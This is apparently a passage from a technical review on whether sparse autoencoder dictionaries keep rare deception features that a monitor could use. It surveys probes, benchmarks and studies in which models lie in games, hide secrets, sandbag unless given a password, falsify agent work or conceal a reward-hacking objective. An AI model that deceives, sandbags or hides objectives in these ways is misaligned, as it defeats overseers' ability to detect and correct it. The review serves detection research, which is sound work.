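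Tests for false alarms need even more data, but ordinary text can supply it. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of tokens would produce 10,000 false alarms for every real case of the one-in-a-million feature. To show that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million, the operator needs about three million ordinary tokens without a false alarm.

Using many negative examples also improves the probe that serves as a reference for the dictionary. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from 1 to 10 positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negatives, rather than as many negatives as positives, improved the best probes' AUC by about 0.05 on both tasks. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive above a random negative. Adding spam examples written by another language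 model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they learned that model's style. An operator who tests a deception latent only on invented lies could be misled in the same way.

### Five tests in order

The operator can narrow down what happened to a feature by answering five questions:

1. Does the model know the concept?
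2. Can a probe detect it from the raw activations?
3. Can a probe detect it from the reconstruction?
4. Can one latent, or a small set, signal it?
5. Can a probe detect it from the residual?

Asking the model was enough to answer the first question for the London boroughs. Deception is harder to test, because a model may give a false answer by mistake. For their honesty probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim used a benchmark in which the model is first asked neutral questions and then pressured to answer falsely. They kept only the cases where the model had answered the neutral questions correctly.

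A probe on the raw activations then shows whether the information is available at the chosen layer. If the probe is linear, with direction $\theta$, its score splits exactly into two parts:

$$\theta^\top x = \theta^\top \hat{x} + \theta^\top (x-\hat{x}).$$

Suppose the probe's average score is 10 points higher on deceptive texts than on honest ones. If 9 of those points come from the residual, the dictionary's reconstruction is missing most of what the probe uses. This comparison needs no new training, so it works even with few examples.

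Training separate probes on the reconstruction and the residual is a useful check, but the results are harder to interpret. A probe on the reconstruction may succeed by using a common feature that often accompanies deception. A probe on the residual may succeed even if deception has its own latent, because a latent that underestimates the feature's strength leaves part of it in the residual.

The reconstruction is a linear function of the latents, so a linear probe on the full set of latents could detect anything that a linear probe detects in the reconstruction. But the probe on the latents might need thousands of them. A feature survives only if one latent or a small set is enough to detect it, which is why the fourth question is separate. The table shows the most likely explanation for each pattern of answers.

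| Raw activations | Reconstruction | Latents | Residual | Likely fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | None works | No | Absent at this layer, or in a form that a linear probe misses |
| Yes | Yes | One catches nearly all cases and little else | Little | Own latent |
| Yes | Yes | One is precise but misses some kinds, which narrower latents catch | Little | Absorption |
| Yes | Yes | Several narrow latents are needed | Little | Splitting |
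| Yes | Weakly | One fires on nearly all cases and on much else | Yes | Hedging |
| Yes | Yes | Only a large set works | Little | Information kept, but no usable latent |
| Yes | No | None works | Yes | Omission |

Results will often fall between the rows, and a feature can match more than one. Checking for the third row also requires labelled examples of each kind of deception.

Probes often work better on raw activations than on latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, compared the two on the 113 datasets that *Shaped SAEs* (2026) later reused. According to Shi and colleagues, probes on latents did worse on average than ordinary probes in every setting, including those with scarce data or unequal classes. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) found the same for sycophancy in Gemma 2, although its latent-based probe put nearly all its weight on a few latents, which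 made it easier to interpret. In a physics model, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.925 for a property that no single latent detected well enough to pass the paper's tests.

### When several latents describe one feature

A search for the single best latent can miss a feature that several latents represent together. In the chess study that Shi and colleagues describe, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 when each property of the board had to match one latent, and 0.85 when a property counted as present if any of several precise latents fired. Linear probes scored 0.98 on both measures. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the information missing from single latents was present in groups of latents.

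When a feature has been split or absorbed, each latent in a group covers some of the cases, so it makes sense to flag the property when *any* of them fires. Other features need *all* the latents in a group to fire, like the two that together pick out New York City. If one latent for false statements and another for a speaker who knows the truth each fired independently on 1% of tokens, they would fire together on one token in 10,000. A feature below the cutoff frequency can therefore survive if it is a combination of common ones. But if the model represents its own deception separately, there may be no such combination.

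With few examples, a search through many latents will also produce false matches. If 1,000 latents unrelated to deception each fire on a tenth of texts, on average one of them will fire on all three texts in a set of three deceptive ones by chance. For each dataset, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) selects the latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a probe on them. An operator who selects latents this way using a handful of lies should test them on lies that weren't used in the selection.

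### What is in the reconstruction error?

Researchers sometimes call the residual "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied it in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map that predicts the residual from the original activation. On new tokens, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE. A similar regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the residual's squared length. Wider SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as narrower ones.

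The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries widened. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers at a fixed L0. They argue that nonlinear error contains fewer features that a wider SAE could still learn than the linearly predictable part does. SAEs trained on each part gave some support for this, though the differences were modest. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable.

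This split can be misleading for very rare features. Suppose the dictionary omits a feature with strength $a$ and probability $p$, and other features add noise of variance $v$ along its direction. The best linear prediction of the feature's strength then explains a fraction

$$R^2 = \frac{p\,a^2}{p\,a^2+v}$$

of its variance. For the deception feature above, $a^2/v$ is about 47 and $p$ is one in a million, so $R^2$ is only about 0.005%. The regression would count nearly all of the missing feature as nonlinear error, although the feature has an ordinary direction and a threshold along it would catch nearly every case. The sample of 247,000 activations would also have only a 22% chance of containing the feature at all. The study is therefore good evidence about the bulk of the error, but it cannot rule out rare linear features in the nonlinear part.

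*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) found that the errors of SAEs were correlated, across about 10,000 tokens, with those of a quite different method that divides attention layers into sparse components. It suggests very rare features, nonlinear structure or dense structure as possible causes. No single very rare feature could produce this pattern in so few tokens, but thousands of different ones together could.

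Some of the error comes from the choice of training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text only. They left less error than Gemma Scope, which uses general text, and a linear map could predict less of the error that remained. This suggests the general dictionaries had missed clinical features they could have represented.

An auditor can also train a second dictionary on the residual left by the first to list what the first one missed. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) does this after describing a model with a dictionary shared across several models. Each new latent needs an explanation and a check on new text. But under the width rule, a second dictionary of equal size adds no more than doubling the first one's width would. It could find moderately rare features, but probably not a feature that occurs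 once in a billion tokens.

### What an optimal dictionary may leave out

Dorrell uses the same kind of argument as for pairs of latents to derive conditions on what an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty may leave in its residual. The small change to test is now an existing latent that fires slightly when the missing feature is present. For a rare on-off feature, this reduces to a simple comparison. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the latent's direction and the feature's, and let the latent's activation rise by a small amount $\varepsilon a$ whenever the feature occurs. The average squared error falls by about $2\varepsilon p a^2\cos\theta$ and the penalty rises by $\lambda\varepsilon p a$. The change does not pay as long as

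$$\cos\theta \le \frac{\lambda}{2a}.$$

The probability $p$ appears on both sides and cancels. An optimal dictionary may therefore leave out a feature, however rare or common it is, as long as no latent's direction is too close to the feature's. Strict parent-child pairs are an exception because of hedging. So a dictionary can pass Dorrell's test and still lack the deception feature.

Dorrell's condition for a dictionary with unlimited width is much stricter. The length of the residual must be at most $\lambda/2$ on every token before adding a latent can no longer help, so one token with a strong missing feature is enough to violate the condition. Real dictionaries are far too narrow to meet it, but it is a reason to inspect the tokens with the largest residuals as well as the average residual.

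The conditions are more useful for detecting when a dictionary no longer suits its data. On computer code, the residuals of Dorrell's web-trained SAE violated them too. The clearest violations involved latents that respond to whitespace in code but to formatting or individual bytes in web text. The dictionary missed structure that it could have captured if it had been trained on code. An operator can run this check on conversations without labelling any of them, but still needs labelled cases to find out whether a deception feature has survived.

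Changing the model can also invalidate an earlier result. Gupte and colleagues studied pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. They prove a limit on how much pruning can raise an SAE's reconstruction error, based on the average squared change in the activations. Pruning methods that take the activations into account do less damage than removing the smallest weights, and SAEs in the middle layers are the most sensitive. The limit applies to the average error, so it does not guarantee that a deception latent still works. The operator would have to test that latent again on the pruned model.

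### What the standard benchmarks measure

SAEBench is the most common set of tests for comparing dictionaries. According to Shi and colleagues, it covers more than 200 SAEs across seven designs, three widths and six sparsity levels. Three of its eight measures are the most relevant to whether a feature has survived.

The absorption score comes from the first-letter test, so it can find gaps in a general feature, but only for spelling.

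A survival test should start from a named concept, and sparse probing does. *Shaped SAEs* explains that the method averages each latent's activations over a text, chooses the few latents that differ most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a classifier on them. Averaging can hide a brief signal. If a deception latent fires on only one token of a 500-token reply, its average is 1/500 of its activation on that token.

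Automated interpretation scores how well a language model's explanation of a latent predicts when the latent fires. In *Shaped SAEs*, the model must distinguish eight passages that activate the latent from eight that strongly activate other latents. This test cannot reveal absorption, because a deception latent that never fires on flattery could still get a perfect score. Reading the texts that most activate a latent has the same limitation.

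An SAE can score well without learning good directions. In one control from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs kept random directions while their other parameters were trained as usual. Shi and colleagues report that such controls scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On sparse probing with one latent, the controls scored 0.69 and ordinary SAEs 0.72, and the gap widened when probes could use five latents. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. These results do not show that the scores are meaningless, because the controls still learned thresholds and other weights.

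A test can give consistent results without measuring the right thing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE. Sparse probing results with five latents varied by at most 0.3%, while one measure of whether an SAE separates concepts varied by 16% to 39% in some settings. But Shi and colleagues reported that, on artificial data with known features, sparse probing accuracy was above 99% for dictionaries whose average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

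### An audit based on rate and distortion

Mencattini and colleagues audited the benchmark using their theory that greater purity requires a higher rate (more active latents) or more distortion (more error). They compared pairs of SAEs in which one had no more active latents and no more error than the other, and was strictly lower on at least one of the two. Under this theory, the SAE with the tighter budget should mix concepts at least as much as the other. If a measure rates it as purer, they count the pair as a violation. A measure that ranked SAEs at random would produce a violation half the time.

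| Measure, on TopK SAEs for Gemma | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 89% |
| Absorption | Near 50% |
| Sparse probing | 35% |

On a set of ReLU SAEs, nearly all the measures tended in the wrong direction. On the TopK set, automated interpretation, the most expensive measure, did worst.

The theorem behind the audit holds without the toy model's assumptions, such as concept directions at right angles, but it applies to the best possible SAE at each budget within a fixed class of SAEs. The audit compares trained SAEs, and a poorly trained one can easily have more error, more active latents and more mixing than a better one.

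Width is probably a bigger problem. For two TopK dictionaries of the same width, the one with fewer active latents usually has more error, so neither has the tighter budget on both measures. Most comparable pairs therefore probably differ in width. A wider dictionary can have less error and also mix concepts less, as in the toy model. Shi and colleagues report that widening SAEs from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved both reconstruction and automated interpretation for every design. The audit would count that pattern as a violation even if the wider dictionaries really were purer.

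The 89% figure is therefore weak evidence against automated interpretation, and the comparison with random directions is a better reason for caution. Even a perfect measure of purity would not be enough to answer the operator's question, because every latent in a dictionary can be pure without any of them representing deception.

### Tests with known features

With artificial data, the experimenter knows every feature and needs no stand-in measure. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could compare each latent with the true directions and with the tokens on which each feature was active. Shi and colleagues note that the best value of L0 differs between the two comparisons, so the dictionary with the most accurate directions may not have the most reliable latents.

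They also describe a toy experiment in which some latents closely matched a feature's direction but never fired when the feature was present. This happened for 2 of the 22 features with a closely matching latent, and for up to 17 in a deliberately degraded dictionary. The operator therefore also has to check that a latent with the right direction fires on known cases.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither matching directions nor matching activations implies the other, even when dictionaries reconstruct their inputs perfectly. For example, two latents can have identical directions but never fire together. To compare whole dictionaries, the paper weights each latent by its average squared activation, so a rare latent counts for very little. This method can also divide the overall difference among individual latents. In larger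 dictionaries, weakly contributing latents together accounted for a substantial part of that difference. An operator who retrains a dictionary should check the deception latent's share of the difference instead of relying on the total.

Artificial benchmarks are a limited test for the deception alarm, because even the rarest features in *SynthSAEBench* are 500 times as common as the one-in-a-million feature. The data are also built as sums of fixed directions, so a method that fails on them has a clear problem, but success doesn't guarantee that it will work on a real model.

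### What if the model has already dropped the feature?

A language model also has to fit many features into limited space. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes a standard toy model of this process, in which a network stores many features $f_i$ in a smaller vector and then rebuilds them. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \omega_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i-f_i')^2\big],$$

where $f_i'$ is the rebuilt value and $\omega_i$ is the feature's importance to the task. Dropping a rare feature of strength $a$ costs about $\omega_i p a^2$, the same form as the width rule with an importance weight. Here, however, the weight reflects how useful the feature is to the network, whereas an ordinary SAE ranks features only by the energy they contribute. A model could keep a faint feature because it matters for its output, and an SAE could then lose it because it is faint.

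A small share of the variance can have a large effect on what a model does, as in an experiment that Shi and colleagues describe. Researchers divided a model's representation of a concept into a part aligned with directions that affect the model's output, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part for the corresponding part of another concept put that other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The experiment covered only one task.

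*Superposition as Lossy Compression* also proposes a measure of how many features a network stores. It takes each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation in an SAE and computes

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

If all latents have equal shares, $F$ equals the number of latents. A latent with a share of one in 100 million would change an $F$ of 10,000 by only about 0.001, and a feature without a latent would contribute nothing. $F$ can therefore measure how heavily a network compresses its features in general, but it cannot show whether the network has dropped a particular rare feature.

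To find that out, the operator has to repeat the first two tests with the probe at several layers. A wider dictionary cannot restore information that a layer lacks, but another layer may have it. If a model has learned the true answer but gives a false one because of who is asking, some of its activations must differ from those that produce an honest reply. That difference may not lie along a single direction or appear at the layer where the operator trained the SAE.

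## What has happened to deception features in practice?

Researchers have found latents related to deception in several language models. Few have checked whether those latents are active when the model itself lies, and the results so far are mixed.

### Deception in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known examples come from the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, where Templeton and colleagues found latents for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, biding one's time, self-improving AI and sycophantic praise. Four of the five latents they list under deception and power-seeking come from the largest dictionary, and so do two of the three they list under sycophancy. This might mean that smaller dictionaries tend to lack such features, but the researchers picked these latents as examples and did not search for each one in every dictionary.

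The texts that activate these latents most strongly are mainly fiction and web comments. For example, the latent for treacherous turns activates on text about companies that add advertising once they dominate a market, and about prosecutors who break their word after a confession. None of the published examples shows a model misleading its user.

Steering tests whether a latent affects behaviour by forcing it to a chosen value while the model runs. Setting the secrecy latent to five times its maximum made Sonnet plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user. This shows that the latent can cause deceptive behaviour, but not that it is active when Sonnet deceives someone without steering.

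Scaling Monosemanticity came closest to testing a real falsehood when Sonnet was asked to forget a word and replied that it had, which it cannot do. One of the latents active just before this reply was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Setting it to twice its maximum activation made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Steering with a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. An alarm limited to latents with "deception" in their descriptions would not have included the conflict latent. But this was a single prompt, and the paper does not report whether any deception latent was also active.

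Templeton and colleagues warn readers not to infer much from deception features, because a model can represent lying without itself lying. They describe the features as plausibly useful for safety and leave it to later work to establish whether they are.

### Silent latents during a game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested latents on lies that models told in a game. They gave each model an invented transcript in which it secretly leads one of two sides. The other players ask which side it is on, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models lied at least once, though Grok 3, for example, lied in only 2 of 10 trials.

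The Gemma 2 experiments used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents. Another language model labeled each latent based on texts that activate it. Latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies, as were latents for political falsehoods and for misinformation in the news. The same latents were also inactive on selected examples of an AI stock trader hiding its use of inside information. Only a latent for secrecy was reliably active.

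The paper reports no activation rates and no comparison with honest answers, so it is hard to tell how well even the secrecy latent would detect deception. Because the game is about secret roles, the latent might be just as active when the model tells the truth.

They also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents, chosen mainly because their labels concerned deception or related behaviour. Turning a latent fully down or fully up did not stop the model from lying about its side, although the same method did stop it from talking about bananas. They report a few exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once sometimes prevented the lie, but also made the text much less coherent. Turning up a latent about people who fall for trickery could make the model lie when it otherwise would not.

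### Why might the latents have stayed silent?

The labels may be wrong. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, provide some evidence on how far to trust them. They studied a game in which impostors must deceive the other players, called crewmates. They took a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B and selected the latents that best separated honest from dishonest answers to factual questions. They then measured how well each latent separated impostors from crewmates, using AUC (0.5 is chance).

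| Label of the latent (shortened) | AUC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud or deception | 0.675 |
| Contexts involving deception or lying | 0.182 |

The last latent was usually more active for crewmates, who spend the game working out who is lying. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it responds to analysis of deception rather than deception itself. Its label could therefore fairly describe the texts it responds to and still mislead an operator who wants to catch lies. Four other latents, all with labels about honesty or the limits of the assistant's knowledge, scored exactly 0.500, as a latent that never fires would.

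These scores are for detecting the player's role, which is not the same as detecting lies, since impostors sometimes tell the truth. The prompt also states each player's role. When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested probes on another model, Phi-4, the AUC reached 1.000 once the probe's input also included that prompt. *Telling FIBS* (2026) separates role from truthfulness with a dataset from the same game. It includes 1,616 false statements by crewmates, whom the researchers told to lie, and 1,616 statements by impostors that contain no falsehood. A latent for lying should fire on the first group but not the second, while a latent for the impostor role would do the opposite.

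The Gemma dictionary could also be missing a deception feature. If the cutoff measured in Sonnet applied to it, its 16,000 latents would cover concepts that occur more often than about once in 16,000 tokens. It has several latents for deception as a topic, so the missing feature would have to be a separate one for the model's own lies. Probes on the raw activations, the reconstruction and the residual could test this, but DeLeeuw and colleagues did not train any.

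Absorption seems less likely to explain the result, since it is less common in narrow dictionaries like this one. In a large set of dictionaries that Shi and colleagues describe, the average absorption rate reached only about 0.35. That rate was measured on spelling, so deception could behave differently. Absorption could keep all four latents inactive on most of the lies only if more specific latents, such as one for false claims about identity, were active instead. DeLeeuw and colleagues searched by label and could have overlooked such latents.

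The model may also represent this kind of lie differently. Its instructions are to play ruthlessly to win, so a false speech could be closer to a move in a game, or to lines in a play, than to betrayal in a novel. The full prompt also includes a sentence saying that deception in speeches breaks the rules, which could help to separate this explanation from wrong labels. A latent for the topic of deception should fire on that sentence even if it does not fire on the lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not specify whether their measurements included the prompt.

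The most plausible explanations seem to be that the features are mislabelled and that deception as a topic differs from the act of deceiving. These overlap, because a label based on stories about liars can be accurate for stories but wrong for the model's own behaviour.

### Keeping a secret on instruction

Steering worked far better when the deception meant keeping a secret. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a random string of characters, told it to keep the string hidden, and then asked for it. They counted a reply as deceptive if the model did not reveal the string. Their dictionaries were transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of a layer from its input instead of rebuilding the input.

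They started from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" and traced which latents led from those words to the reply. They kept the 112 latents that could reverse the model's choice when steered. Suppressing the ten most common of these made the model reveal the secret on every prompt where it had concealed it. Suppressing only two of the ten, the latents for secrets and for obscuring information, had the same effect, while other pairs from the ten made the model reveal the secret on an average of 46% of those prompts.

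Amplifying the ten latents worked less well. The model concealed the string in only 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it, and revealed the string in half of the cases where it had previously concealed it. Some of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the model generally.

The model was also following an instruction, so suppressing latents for secrecy may have made it worse at following that instruction without affecting any general ability to deceive. Lim and colleagues describe the latents as a possible basis for early detection, but did not test them on lies the model told without instruction to further its own goals.

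Secrecy latents appeared in all three models. In Sonnet, one could make the model plan a lie. In Gemma, one was active during the game. In Qwen, suppressing two related latents made the model reveal its secret. Secrecy is common in ordinary text, and the Sonnet latent was already in the smallest dictionary, as the width rule predicts for common features. But people and models also keep secrets for legitimate reasons, so an alarm based on these latents could produce many false positives.

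### Latents compared with raw activations

*Beyond Liars' Bench* tested whether a classifier that combines many latents can detect lies even if no single latent does. It used Gemma-2-27B with a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 latents at layer 31. The probes were trained on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested on four other kinds of deception. The table gives AUC for a standard linear probe and for a second probe trained on half of each test set.

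| Kind of deception | Trained on other lies: raw / latents | Trained on the same kind: raw / latents |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| False answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

When the probe was trained on other lies, it scored close to chance or worse on three of the four tests, with either raw activations or latents as input. The similar scores therefore mostly reflect poor detection with both inputs. At the default threshold, the probe also caught fewer lies with latents. For denials of hazardous knowledge, it caught 32% with raw activations and 13% with latents.

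The probes in the last column are more informative about the dictionary. They use the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. Probes that used the same follow-up but were trained on the other lies scored only 0.41 to 0.58, so the improvement came from the training examples. Since latents did about as well as raw activations here, the dictionary seems to have kept most of the information about these lies. However, probes trained on one kind of lie failed to transfer to another. On the last test, the probe tended to rank false denials as more honest than truthful answers, which suggests that a single direction for all lies may not exist.

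Probes on raw activations have been inconsistent in other settings too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes models that deliberately performed badly on tests unless they received a password. Deception probes scored one such model, Cedar, clearly higher when it was underperforming than when it had the password, but scored another, Oak, no higher.

A probe with a high AUC may still miss too many cases to serve as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained probes to detect falsified work by AI agents and reports an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed their transcripts. The result thus shows that one model's activations can be used to detect another model's deception, which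 is again closer to detecting that a model represents a lie than that it is telling one.

### Harmful intent, and what a failed probe means

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar comparison for a different safety concept, whether a user intends harm. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 prompts. They tested the probes on 3,850 other prompts from different datasets, including new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

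A linear probe on raw activations was nearly perfect even on the new prompts, and the best single latent did worse. Probes with five or more latents nearly matched the linear probe on prompts like those in training but did worse on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They also mention work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

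Latents did help the researchers inspect their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected such differences before the comparison, which probably improved the ordinary probes as well.

DeepMind researchers concluded that current SAEs do not find the concepts needed for this task, and their team moved away from SAE research, partly because of other disappointing results. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that such experiments do not test whether a dictionary is complete. He argued that even with an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly and completely, a probe on a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend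 on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a small gap between the two kinds of probe would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggests the SAE has failed to find the right concepts.

Marks is right about completeness, because a complete dictionary might have no single latent for harmful intent if it is a combination of many simpler concepts. Smith and colleagues also ran a more direct test by training a probe on the reconstruction. It generally performed only slightly worse than a probe on the raw activations, so the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information but far from all of it. Whatever its cause, the result is still discouraging for an operator who needs one latent, or a few, to work on unfamiliar prompts.

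### Audits of models with hidden objectives

SAEs have worked better as tools for investigators than as automatic detectors. In 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* reported an experiment in which a model was trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, using SAEs among other techniques.

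An audit can succeed even if no latent reliably detects deception, because a latent that is active in a strange place may suggest an idea that the team can test in other ways. But the SAE may not have been essential in this audit, since Marks later said that semantic search, which finds text by meaning, was a good alternative.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. An informal analysis of the release compared 3,573 pairs of replies. Each pair answered the same prompt, with one reply hiding the model's objective and the other admitting it. Of about 65,000 latents, 43 were significantly more active on average when the model processed the concealing replies. The difference disappeared when the average included the whole conversation.

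These latents may reflect style more than concealment. One is active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on praise for the user's question followed by a change of subject. The model also read prepared replies instead of writing its own. When the original Llama model read the same replies, the difference in the praise latent was about half as large, so part of the effect existed before any training to deceive. Another latent showed almost no difference in the original model, which makes it a better candidate for something the training introduced.

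Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released a larger set of test cases, consisting of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that the models do not reveal when asked. Because each model's hidden behaviour is known to the experimenters, researchers could use such models to measure how often a dictionary has a latent for a hidden behaviour, and whether wider dictionaries have one more often.

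### How rare is deception in the training text?

Deception as a subject is common. DeLeeuw and colleagues note that emails from Enron, a company that collapsed after a fraud, make up about 0.16% of the Pile, a collection of text for training language models. Most of those emails are presumably routine, but if even one token in twenty concerned deception, the subject would come up about once in 12,500 tokens of the Pile from this archive alone. By the Sonnet rule, that is often enough for a dictionary with 16,000 latents.

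A dictionary could have many latents for lies in stories and none for the model's own strategic lies, because the model's own may be much rarer in the training text. To use invented frequencies, suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains such a lie, and that the lie takes up 50 of the conversation's 1,000 tokens. A feature active only during these lies would occur once in 200,000 tokens of conversation, so a dictionary trained only on conversations would need about 200,000 working latents to cover it. If conversations made up 1% of the training text, it would need about 20 million, more than the largest Sonnet dictionary had.

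The problem is smaller if the model uses the same features in both settings, and there is some evidence that it can. The Sonnet dictionaries were trained without conversations in the model's chat format, yet Templeton and colleagues found several latents active across a wide range of such conversations. One of these seems, in ordinary text, to represent dialogue and the idea of an assistant. If Sonnet represents its own lies as it represents those of a character in a novel, a latent learned from novels could detect Sonnet's lies too.

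Smith and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of training text matters. Their original SAEs were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, but not on replies by the chat model. Further training on real conversations clearly improved the best single latent for detecting harmful intent, though not enough to match an ordinary probe. Adding repeated copies of the probe's own training prompts made no clear difference. This suggests that rarity was not the main obstacle, though the measurements were noisy. Harmful requests are also probably much more common than strategic lies, so the result may not apply to deception.

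### Following one feature through several widths

No published study appears to have run the most direct test of the width rule, which is to track one deception feature across progressively narrower dictionaries for the same model. The studies above used dictionaries with about 16,000 to 34 million latents, but they also differed in model and kind of deception, so their results cannot show the effect of width alone.

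Lieberum and colleagues have released suitable sets of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Within each set, the width doubles from one dictionary to the next, from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, with the same training data and matching sparsity settings. If the Sonnet rule holds for them, the cutoff should fall from about once in 16,000 tokens in the narrowest dictionary to once in 524,000 in the widest. A latent for deception as a topic should then exist at every width, possibly with more gaps in the wider dictionaries. The hypothetical feature that occurs once in 200,000 tokens should first appear in the dictionary with 262,000 latents.

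An experimenter could use labelled lies to find the best latent at each width, then measure how many lies it catches and how often it fires on honest text. A probe on the raw activations would show whether the feature was present at all. These dictionaries were trained on the base versions of Gemma 2, which have not been trained to act as assistants, so they are better suited for tracking the concept of deception than for tracking a chat model's own lies.

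## Can training keep rare safety-relevant features?

If a deception feature had no latent at a given width, the operator could train a much wider dictionary or change the training so that the feature ranks higher at the same width. The width rule ranks features by $wpa^2$, where $w$ is importance weight, $p$ is frequency and $a$ is strength. Choosing training text that contains the feature more often raises $p$. A tilted loss raises $w$ on tokens that the dictionary reconstructs badly, and measuring error at the model's output replaces $a^2$ with the feature's effect on that output. An operator can also reserve latents for a feature so that other features can't take them.

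### Making the feature more common

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) introduced specialised SAEs in *Decoding Dark Matter*. To make one, they take a small sample of text on a subject (the seed), search the language model's pretraining text for similar passages, and continue training a general SAE on those passages. They compared three search methods. BM25 picks passages that share distinctive words with the seed. Dense retrieval turns passages into vectors and picks those closest to the seed's vector. TracIn picks passages that would change the SAE's weights in the same direction as the seed would.

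For physics, researchers used retrieval to expand a seed of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million, then fine-tuned a dictionary with 16,384 latents on the result. They measured how well the language model predicted physics text when it ran on the dictionary's reconstructions of its activations. Dense retrieval beat BM25, especially on text in a different format from the seed, and reranking the passages with TracIn helped slightly. All three methods beat fine-tuning on unselected text. Training repeatedly on the seed made results worse on the new format, so an operator with a few recorded lies should use them mainly to search for more examples.

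Another test used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it relied on gender. Muhamed and colleagues removed latents linked to gender and measured accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, such as male nurses. That accuracy was 76.0% with general dictionaries and 88.5% with specialised ones, which were trained on text selected using only five seed biographies. With dictionaries an eighth as wide, it was 48.6% and 78.8% respectively. Selected text therefore helped more when latents were scarce, as the width rule predicts. But gender is common in biographies, so the experiment did not test a rare feature.

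Searching for a rare feature can raise its frequency in the training data but cannot create new examples of it. If a feature occurs once in a billion tokens, a perfect search of ten billion tokens finds ten examples. In a selection of 13.9 million tokens that includes all ten, the feature would occur once per 1.4 million tokens, about 700 times as often as before. By the Sonnet rule, a dictionary with about 1.4 million working latents could cover it. However, ten examples are far fewer than the 1,200 or more distinct activations per latent at which reconstruction levelled off on Llama 3.1 8B, so the operator would have to write or generate more.

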